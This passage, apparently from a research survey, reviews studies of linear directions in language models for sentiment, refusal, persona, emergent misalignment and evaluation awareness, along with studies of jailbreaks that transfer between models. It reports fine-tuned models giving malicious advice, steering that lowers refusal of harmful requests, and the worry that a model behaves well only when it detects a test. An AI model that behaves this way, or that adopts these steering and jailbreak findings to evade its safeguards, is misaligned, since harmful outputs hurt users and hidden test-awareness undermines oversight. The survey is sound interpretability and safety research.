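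The researchers wrote short film reviews from a template ("I thought this movie was" plus an adjective, and so on) and recorded the activation at the adjective. From 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, they computed a direction in five ways. Two of them were the difference in means and logistic regression, which use the positive and negative labels. The other three work as follows:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which the activations vary most, without using the labels.
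- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, also without labels, and takes the line between their centres.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until changing the activations along it has the largest possible effect on the model's answer.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of the sentiment directions found by different methods had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. The two methods that don't use labels probably agree with the others because the adjectives differ mainly in sentiment, which makes it the first thing any method would find in them.

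The directions also work on text unlike the template. Tigges and colleagues took tokens that scored in the top or bottom 0.1% on ordinary web pages, and asked GPT-4 whether each was positive or negative in context. GPT-4's answers matched the direction 78–89% of the time, depending on the method. The activation at a negated word changes sign as the model processes it. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" moves from the negative side to the positive side within a few layers. Across 27 such examples, 78–100% changed sign between the first and tenth layers. As with truth, the model seems to take several layers to account for negation.

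To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers replaced each activation's component along it with the component from a text of opposite sentiment:

a − d̂(d̂·a) + d̂(d̂·a′)

Here a is the original activation, a′ is the activation from the other text, and d̂ is the direction. Suppose d̂ is (1, 0), a positive review's activation is (3, 0.7), and a negative review's is (1, 0.2). The positive review's activation then moves to (1, 0.7), whereas ablation would move it to (0, 0.7).

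The table shows how often this replacement reversed Pythia 1.4B's classification, at the best layer for each method. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews rated by people.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 17% |
| Difference in means | 82% | 17% |
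| K-means | 73% | 15% |
| PCA | 73% | 12% |
| Random | 0% | 1% |

Tigges and colleagues interpret the high cosines as a sign that all five methods approximate the same direction. The results on real reviews make this a bit less convincing, because one method flips about three times as many verdicts as the others. Such a gap is possible even when the cosine is high. In GPT-2 small, the cosine between the DAS direction and the difference in means was 0.87, so the part of one vector perpendicular to the other is still about half as long as the whole vector.

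DAS might have done better because it searches for exactly this causal effect, but it searched only on the template reviews, so overfitting alone doesn't explain its advantage on real ones. A single dimension generalised best, at least for reversing the verdict on a film. The share of real reviews DAS flipped fell to 49% with two dimensions and 39% with three.

### Sentiment gathered at commas and names

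A model doesn't keep sentiment only at emotional words. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B little stories in which one person hates parties, another loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. A story might contain "John hates parties," and end with "John feels very", after which the model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". The information travels in roughly three steps:

1. The comma after "John hates parties" takes up the attitude that the clause expresses.
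2. When the name comes up again near the end, attention heads at "John" and "feels" read mainly from that comma.
3. The last token reads from "John" and "feels", and the model predicts John's mood.

A comma is a sensible place to store this because it comes after the whole clause. Each token can draw only on the text before it, so the activation at "hates" can't include what John hates.

The researchers checked this by replacing activations with ones from a story in which the two people's attitudes were reversed. They held the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't compensate by reading from other tokens. Replacing the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right mood by 38%, replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%, and replacing both reduced it by 75%. In a version with full stops instead of commas, the relative effect of the full stops grew with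 distance. They had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times the effect after 22 tokens of irrelevant text.

The effect is also large in real reviews. The test used Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the ablation removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

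Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the total effect. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points. Almost everything the commas contributed to this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

The position at which researchers read an activation can determine what they find, which matters when comparing directions across models. Information may collect at the template markers used in refusal studies the same way it does at commas, though the sentiment experiments don't test this.

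### How tone and audience change the representation

Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

In natural text, positive and negative examples usually differ in topic as well as sentiment. Du and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o describe each of 221 events in 16 ways. Every event has a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome has eight versions, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). In one event, a restaurant changes its reservation times and explains the change either well or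 badly. The formal version of the bad outcome mentions inadequate communication and delays for patrons, while the version for children says that people had to wait longer.

For each event and style, the researchers subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from the one for the good outcome. A simplified formula shows what this leaves:

activation ≈ event + s·b + t + s·m

Here s is +1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one, b is the sentiment direction common to all styles, t is the effect of the style regardless of sentiment, and m is how the style changes the expression of sentiment. Subtracting the bad-outcome version from the good-outcome version cancels the event and t, leaving 2(b + m). This has the same form as Bürger and colleagues' account of truth, with style in place of negation.

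The shared direction was very stable. It was computed from 155 events and compared with average differences from 33 new ones, separately for tone and audience. The median cosines were between 0.953 and 0.975. These comparisons are within each model, so they don't show that Llama's sentiment direction matches Mistral's.

The shared direction accounts for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, so removing it leaves 83–91% of the length. Averaging explains how the shared direction can be a minor part of individual differences but make up most of their average. Suppose each difference has a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 2. Its cosine with the shared direction is only 0.45, and removing that direction leaves 89% of its length. Averaging over 33 events largely cancels the unrelated parts, reducing their length to about 2/√33, or 0.35, so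 the average has a cosine of 0.94 with the shared direction.

Tone and audience do not account for the whole remainder, because descriptions of good and bad outcomes still use different words, and those words vary from event to event. Du and colleagues therefore tested whether the remainder for a new event was closest to the average remainder for its own style. Accuracy exceeded a threshold from shuffled labels by 11–36 percentage points for tone and 5–33 points for audience, so some of the remainder does depend on style in all three models.

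They then erased a three-dimensional subspace for tone or audience. This reduced their measures of tone structure to 46–54% of the original and their measures of audience structure to 54–64%, while erasing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They took these measurements from the models' activations, not from text the models wrote.

In a steering experiment, researchers prompted Llama to write in one tone while adding a vector for another. GPT-4o compared the steered sentences with four kinds of control, including random vectors and vectors for the wrong tone, and judged that the steered sentence better matched the target tone in 93% of 608 comparisons. The steered sentence kept the intended good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 cases.

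This is good evidence that one can change Llama's tone without changing its sentiment, but it isn't really evidence about the remainder, m. Averaging each tone vector over good and bad outcomes cancels m in the formula and leaves t, whereas the earlier subtraction cancelled t and left m. Testing whether m affects behaviour would require adding it with opposite signs to positive and negative text.

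### Sentiment as a baseline for refusal

Sentiment and refusal directions are similar in several ways. Sixty adjectives were enough to find the sentiment direction, and Joad and colleagues report that small random samples of prompts give almost the same refusal direction as the full data, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96. PCA without labels also finds refusal in small Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models, according to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) finds that in each of eight models, the model's own refusal direction affects refusal far more than random directions do. Both concepts also have structure that a single direction doesn't capture.

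The sentiment results suggest that safety-relevant directions would be almost as likely to recur across model families without a special safety mechanism, so their recurrence is weak evidence for one. Separately trained models form usable directions for sentiment, though nobody trained them to handle it safely. In Kim and Han's comparison of four model families, mathematics had a slightly higher average cosine than refusal, though sentiment had a lower one. We therefore learn little about how safety training works from finding a refusal direction in another model by itself.

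Refusal and sentiment may recur for different reasons. Models could learn sentiment from ordinary text and refusal from similar post-training. Sentiment is also an unusually favourable comparison, since it is common, easy to label and roughly one-dimensional. A fairer baseline would be the share of arbitrarily chosen concepts that have a working direction in every family, though published results could overstate this share because researchers are more likely to publish the concepts that work.

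### Effects on refusal and sycophancy

Sentiment has some bearing on safety, because changing a model's emotional tone can change whether it refuses. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for two axes that psychologists use to describe emotion. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, which is close to sentiment, and arousal runs from calm to excited. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, then found the combinations of these vectors that best matched each model's own ratings of the emotion words. In all three models, the emotions lay roughly on a circle when plotted on these axes. Sun and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic independently found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

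Arousal affected refusal more consistently than valence did. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama refused 86.5% without steering, 59.5% with higher arousal and 93.5% with lower arousal. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern, going from 89.5% without steering to 67% with higher arousal and 95.5% with lower arousal at the strongest settings. Negative valence raised Llama's refusals on XSTest from 8% to 55%, but valence had a less consistent effect on the other tests. Stronger steering had larger effects in Llama but also produced a lot of abnormal text.

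Steering along the same axes also affected sycophancy, which the study measured as choosing the answer that matches the user's stated opinion. On political questions, Llama agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 84% with higher arousal, 61% with lower arousal and 47% with negative valence. On another set of questions, both positive and negative valence reduced agreement. These tests don't cover flattery.

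Nine random controls had little effect on the refusal rate. This is odd because some of them were directions in the valence-arousal plane. Any direction in that plane is a mixture of the two axes, so at least some of those controls should have changed the rate.

Sun and colleagues propose that the effect works through vocabulary. Words that typically open a refusal, such as "can't", are lower in valence and arousal than words such as "Here" and "Yes", so moving along the axes changes which opening is more likely. In their main test, they froze the scores of 21 such words at their initial values while Llama wrote its reply. The refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. But "I" is a very likely first word, so freezing its score keeps it high at every later step, which might produce garbled text that the classifier doesn't count as a refusal.

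Du and colleagues warn that control over tone could make messages more persuasive or emotionally manipulative, particularly in mental health support, but their experiments don't measure any effect on readers.

The results on valence also make sentiment harder to use as a control. Harmful requests are presumably more negative in tone than everyday tasks, so a difference in means between them may contain some sentiment, which could account for part of its effect on refusal. One could check this by removing the valence component from a refusal direction, rescaling the direction to its original length and repeating the steering test in each family.

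## Directions for persona, misalignment and awareness of being tested

Refusal, truth and sentiment are fairly narrow properties that a single request or sentence is enough to show. Researchers have also looked for directions that track broader properties of a chat model: which character it plays, whether fine-tuning has made it generally malicious, and whether it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They have found candidate directions for all three in several model families. The evidence that families share these directions is fairly good for persona and much weaker for the other two.

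### The Assistant Axis

A base model can continue text in the voice of almost any character, and post-training teaches it to answer as a helpful AI assistant. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or malice. They found the malice vector by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be evil with those when it was instructed to be kind. They used persona vectors to monitor and steer a model's character and to detect changes caused by fine-tuning.

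*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extended this method from traits to whole characters. The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and bard, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play each one. For each role, every model answered 240 questions under five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

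They then ran PCA on the role vectors. Each component after the first is the line of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the earlier ones. In all three models, the first component has roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant at one end and roles such as trickster, ghost and bard at the other. A model's average activation when it answers as itself lies close to the consultant end. If the roles span a range from 0 to 1 on each component, this average is 0.03 from that end on the first component and at least 0.27 from either end on the next nine.

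The first components have 4,608 entries in Gemma, 5,120 in Qwen and 8,192 in Llama, so the cosine similarity between them is undefined. Lu and colleagues instead calculate each role's loading, which is the cosine similarity between the role's vector and the component. Both vectors come from the same model, so differences between models in width and axis orientation don't matter. Each model gets a list with one number per role, and the lists can be compared because the roles are the same in every model.

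For example, suppose that consultant, bard and ghost have loadings of 0.8, −0.6 and −0.7 in one model and 0.7, −0.5 and −0.8 in another. The correlation between the two lists is 0.99, and it can be computed even if the two models' vectors have different numbers of entries. This method is much like Kim and Han's anchor coordinates, but it uses roles instead of anchor texts.

The first component has a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. The second has a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles to systematic ones. The third components of Qwen and Llama have a correlation of 0.56, and neither resembles Gemma's.

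The lower correlations are a useful control that Kim and Han's comparison lacked, because they show that the method doesn't make all directions look alike. But they may exaggerate the differences between models. PCA ranks components by how much variation they account for, so Gemma's third component could match Llama's fourth.

The three models therefore separate the roles in nearly the same way, but some of that separation may come from style. Each vector is an average over whole answers, and a bard's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and sentence structure as well as in character. Steering is a better test of whether the direction affects which character the model plays.

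### Steering along the axis

For steering, Lu and colleagues took the model's average activation when answering as itself and subtracted the average activation for the roles it fully played. They call this direction the Assistant Axis. The axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model.

The first test used roles such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally adopt while still calling themselves AI models. Steering away from the assistant end made them more likely to stop doing so. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen tended to invent human lives and Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, while Llama did both about equally. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical,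 poetic prose. The assistant end seems to be more similar across the families than the opposite end.

Prompts that ask a model to play a character who would help with something harmful produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time without steering. Steering toward the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers far less common, mostly by leading the models to offer harmless suggestions rather than refuse. The axis therefore has a different effect from the refusal direction, though both reduce harmful answers.

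Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention called activation capping. It changes an activation only if its score along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

x − v̂·min(v̂·x − τ, 0)

If τ is 2 and an activation scores 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 along the axis to bring the score up to 2. An activation that scores 3 stays as it is. Capping several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, so the figure is probably a little optimistic. The main results also don't include a comparison with random directions.

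All three models also drifted away from the assistant end in simulated conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, without any jailbreak attempt. They stayed near it in conversations about coding or writing.

The axis may partly predate chat training. Lu and colleagues ran answers written by Gemma's chat model through its base model and got nearly identical components. But those answers were already written in character, so the result shows only that the base model represents the differences between the texts in the same way, not that it would produce those characters itself.

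Steering base models gives more direct evidence. The researchers added the chat models' axes to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had these models continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations mentioned supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often. This suggests that the assistant builds on helpful human characters from pretraining.

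### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character by accident. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became similarly misaligned.

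Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They tested 1,000 components that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning. One, which they call the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The same component was active in all the misaligned models they examined, so harmful fine-tuning may strengthen a character that GPT-4o can already represent. But these experiments don't test whether other model families have the same component.

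A single model may also have more than one misalignment direction. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on different harmful datasets and found that the cosine similarities between their misalignment directions were mostly above 0.8. Raw cosines are informative here because the models inherited their axes from the same parent. Li, Dai and colleagues made the same comparison with more varied training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

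| Parent model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic opinions | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
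| Qwen2.5 32B | bad medical advice and aesthetic opinions rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when both datasets consist of ordinary questions and answers, and much less similar when one consists of code. A low cosine doesn't rule out similar effects, but here the effects differed too. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned, while ablating its own direction made it less misaligned.

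Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to prompts that resembled the training data. They measured resemblance by the distance between a prompt's activation and the average activation for the training prompts, both taken from the model before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern.

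They take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't switch a model to an evil persona. It does seem to rule out a complete switch, which would affect all prompts about equally. But it is still compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding if fine-tuning activates the toxic persona mainly on prompts like those in the training data.

### Misalignment directions carried between families

Because the direction depends heavily on the training data, a fair comparison between families has to use the same data for each. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 3 3B) on the same insecure code.

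Syed measured misalignment as "code spillover", which is how many replies to 115 prompts contained code or references to insecure programming. The count rose from 4 in each original model to between 43 and 76 after fine-tuning. This measure is questionable, because unrequested code need not be harmful. Wang and colleagues looked for malicious, illegal or unethical content and don't count unrequested code as misalignment.

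For each model, Syed ran the 115 prompts through the original and fine-tuned versions and took the difference between their average activations at the last layer. A threshold along this direction separates the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four families. But both sets of activations come from the same prompts, so the direction detects that fine-tuning has changed the model. It hasn't been shown to distinguish misaligned replies from harmless ones.

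To check that the direction reflects insecure code and not fine-tuning in general, Syed trained another copy of Qwen on secure code. The accuracy for that copy was 50.0%, with an effect size of 0.0. This result is suspicious because training on a dataset of code would normally change the average activation at least a little. Along a difference in means, the average gap between the two versions' scores equals the length of that difference, so the effect size can be 0 only if training left the average activation practically unchanged. One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned weights weren't active during that measurement.

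Syed then subtracted each model's direction while the fine-tuned model ran. Syed used ridge regression, as described earlier, to fit a linear map for each pair of models and transfer directions between families. The table shows the change in the number of replies with code spillover, out of 115, at the most effective strength.

| Model steered | Its own direction | Carried from Qwen | Carried from Gemma | Carried from Llama | Carried from Ministral |
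|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −38 | — | −43 | 0 | −1 |
| Gemma | −21 | 0 | — | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | −51 | −46 | −23 | — | −13 |
| Ministral | −38 | −25 | −20 | 0 | — |

With its own direction, each model produced 21 to 51 fewer such replies, a reduction of 18 to 44 percentage points. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors of the same length changed the count by at most two. The result for Gemma is borderline, because one random vector had at least half the effect of the real direction and three others did not.

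Adding the directions to the original models did much less. Spillover rose from 4 replies to 14 in Qwen and stayed at 4 in the other three models. The refusal direction, by contrast, could remove refusals and cause them.

Six of the twelve carried vectors also reduced spillover, by up to 46 replies. Syed compared each of these six with three controls of the same length: a random vector, a vector perpendicular to the carried one, and a vector from the wrong model or layer. The random vector had at least half the carried vector's effect in all six cases, and the other two controls each did in five.

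A random-vector control undermines the claim that vectors carried from one model to another act through a shared misalignment direction. Subtracting Qwen's vector reduced Llama's spillover from 79 replies to 33, but subtracting a random vector also removed at least 23 of those replies. If a large change in almost any direction makes Llama write less code, Qwen's vector would have a large effect whether or not the two models represent misalignment in the same way.

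The families could still have a direction in common despite the failed controls. Syed's threshold is half the real effect, so part of the reduction could be specific to the carried vector.

The vectors' lengths might explain much of the result. In Llama, random vectors as long as the model's own direction did almost nothing, but random vectors as long as the one carried from Qwen removed at least 23 replies. Both tests used the same layer, so the carried vector must have been longer or applied at a greater strength. Rescaling each carried vector to the length of the receiving model's own would make the test fairer.

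Vectors from Gemma affected every other model, while vectors from Llama affected none. Syed interprets this as a division between good "donors" and good "receivers", but differences in the vectors' lengths might also explain it.

Used as probes, the carried directions distinguished fine-tuned models from originals with 72–93% accuracy in eleven of the twelve pairs. But when Gemma was the receiving model, the confidence intervals ran from 20% or less to 97%, so those results are very weak evidence.

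### Shared attention heads within one parent model

Fine-tuned copies of a single model can be compared in more detail because their attention heads keep the same positions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. They computed a misalignment direction for each copy, then transferred the output of one head at a time from the copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward that direction.

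Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the rankings of the 368 candidates were unrelated, the expected number of heads in all three top fives would be about 0.001.

The researchers also did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies out of 144 per condition.

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
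|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads also seem to function similarly in each copy. In another test, Haseeb and Tahir measured how much each copy preferred misaligned replies over aligned ones. They replaced the outputs of the three shared heads with those from another copy. This preserved between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference.

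This is good evidence that the three copies became misaligned in partly the same way, although it comes from one training run per dataset and only nine test prompts. All the datasets also consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found similar directions for that kind of data, so a copy trained on insecure code would be a harder test. The result can't be extended directly to other families, because head positions don't correspond between separately trained models.

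### Detecting whether a prompt is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, or "deployment". If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, safety evaluations would give a misleading picture of its behaviour in deployment. Several researchers have looked for a direction that tracks evaluation awareness.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied six sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Manek computed each direction at the answer token, using 203 pairs of prompts with contrasting answers, such as "A" and "B". One answer in each pair labelled the prompt as a test and the other as deployment. Manek then scored 400 other prompts by averaging over all their tokens. At the best layer, the AUROC ranged from 0.586 in Gemma 2 27B to 0.873 in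 Llama 3.2 1B.

Probes didn't consistently work better in larger models. Their AUROC fell with model size in Gemma and went up and down in Qwen. The best layer tended to be near the end of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models and earlier in the largest ones, while in Llama it was near the middle. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and deployment more abstractly, which would make it available in earlier layers.

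The result for Qwen2.5 14B points to a simpler explanation. Its best layer is at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of the model's 48 layers. Manek recorded activations before each layer's computation, so the activations for this layer are just the embeddings of individual tokens. A direction computed there from the answer tokens can contain only the embeddings of answers such as "A" and "B", and a prompt's score depends only on which tokens it contains.

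This probe still reached an AUROC of 0.754, higher than at any later layer. The model has not yet processed the prompt at this point, so the probe can't be detecting anything the model has inferred about being tested.

Manek also notes that the AUROC measures separation only "up to polarity". A high score along a direction might therefore indicate a test in one model and deployment in another, and it would be hard to call the two directions the same.

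*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used contrasts that were easier to interpret. It reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differ only in wording, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The resulting directions were tested on real user messages and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The six models were two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, plus Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 49B, a derivative of Llama 3.3. At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in every model.

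Nemotron is a partial exception. At the last token, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but stayed near chance in later ones. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the probe worked in the middle layers too. The information was evidently still in the model but no longer readable along that direction at the last token. As with sentiment at commas, whether a direction seems to recur can depend on which token is probed.

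The probe scores were barely related to what the models wrote. On MASK questions, a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the probe scores never exceeded 0.19, which is about what random directions produced.

Steering had a clearer effect. In the Qwen and Olmo models, pushing activations toward the "evaluator" side raised the judge's average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, although Qwen3 32B responded irregularly and sometimes gave empty replies. So the direction can make models mention being tested, but this doesn't show that an ordinary benchmark question activates the same idea.

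In Olmo, the probe also separated the two kinds of prompt before post-training. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with those of the post-trained versions at 7 billion parameters, and 0.83 at 32 billion. The post-trained versions' directions were almost identical to one another, with cosine similarities of 0.998 or more.

### Awareness or prompt style?

Benchmark questions often have a recognisable format, such as four options labelled A to D, while real users write more loosely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used four groups of prompts to separate the effects of format and purpose in Llama 3.1 8B. The first group contained ordinary benchmark questions, and the second contained ordinary user messages. The third contained user messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the fourth contained opening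 lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual conversation.

Devbunova trained one probe only on the two ordinary groups, as earlier studies had done, and another on all four.

| Prompts | Labelled as tests by the first probe | Labelled as tests by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark prompts that look casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
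| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detects format almost perfectly but does not detect purpose at all. It seems to rely on layout, since rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the real distinction between evaluation and deployment seems too strong. Each group of prompts comes from its own source, so the probe could succeed by learning quirks of those sources, such as the phrasing of the model that did the rewriting. The opening line of a dialogue also gives a model little reason to infer that it is being tested. When Devbunova tried the probe on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests written for testing models, it labelled every prompt as deployment.

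Heidari and colleagues argue that their direction is unlikely to reflect style, because the two prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic. This makes the direction easier to trust, but the user messages and MASK questions in their test still differ in all three respects. A direction from well-matched pairs can separate two collections of text for reasons unrelated to the pairs, as Manek's result at the first layer shows.

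These studies show that separately trained models distinguish typical benchmark prompts from typical user messages, but not that the models share a direction for awareness of being tested. None of the studies transfers a probe from one family to another. A useful experiment would be to apply Heidari and colleagues' directions to Devbunova's four groups in several families. If the scores followed format, the probes would mostly be detecting style. To test for awareness, researchers would also need prompts that are identical except for credible evidence about their purpose, such as a document in the conversation showing that the replies will go to a real customer.

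## Jailbreaks that work on several models as evidence of shared mechanisms

The evidence so far comes from inside the models, but anyone can observe a jailbreak in what a model writes. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. It transfers if it succeeds on one model, the source, and also on another, the target. Transfer between a Llama and a Qwen model is by itself fairly weak evidence that refusal works the same way in both, though that may be true.

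### Similar models share more failures

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how well jailbreaks transfer between 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The final version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The researchers applied 33 known jailbreak types to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how useful and harmful it was. A single reply would have been unreliable, because for nearly one input in five the ten scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

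A jailbreak's strength on the source model is its average score there. It succeeds on the target model if at least one of the target's ten replies scores 0.5 or higher. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, the researchers calculated an AUROC, which is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the target is stronger on the source than one that fails on the target.

The AUROC measures whether two models are vulnerable to the same inputs, not how vulnerable they are. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target, the AUROC would still be 1 as long as those ten were the strongest on the source.

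To measure the similarity of two models, the researchers used 10,000 ordinary prompts and no harmful ones. They recorded each prompt's activation at its last token, four fifths of the way through the model, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. They did this separately in each model and compared the lists, using a version of a measure from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). In a toy version with four prompts and one neighbour each, the lists might look like this:

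| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| bread recipe | cake recipe | poem about bread |
| cake recipe | bread recipe | bread recipe |
| poem about bread | poem about rain | bread recipe |
| poem about rain | poem about bread | poem about bread |

Model A groups the prompts by task, while model B puts the two texts about bread together. Their neighbours match in two rows. The table contains six distinct prompt–neighbour pairs, so the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33.

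Rotating a model's axes doesn't change which activations are closest, so the measure avoids the problem with raw cosines. With 100 neighbours from 10,000 prompts, unrelated lists would score about 0.005. A score of 0.5 means that two models agree on about 67 of the 100 neighbours, and the researchers rarely saw higher scores. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score rises to 1 as the number of neighbours approaches the size of the collection, so these numbers have no absolute meaning.

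The study found that the stronger a jailbreak was on the source model, the more likely it was to succeed on the target, and that this relationship was closer when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high AUROC. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for something else.

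The results support inferring shared failures from similar representations. Inferring a shared mechanism from a shared failure is much less safe, because dissimilar models can share failures too.

The correlation looks stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell, Brinkmann and He conclude that it increases with scale. But they averaged the two directions of transfer, which leaves 190 pairs of models in the full study and only 15 among the large models. Those 15 pairs come from six models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

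Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that greater model width or depth can inflate similarity scores. The transfer results are also optimistic because they use the layer that best predicted transfer.

Models from the same family were usually more similar, and they share training data, so family membership could produce some of the correlation. Grouping models by family isn't straightforward, though. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between transfer and another similarity measure within families. But it counted Phi-2 and Baichuan2 as members of the Llama family because their activations resembled Llama's, and it left out Gemma and DeepSeek because their activations didn't fit their nominal groups.

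### Raising similarity on purpose

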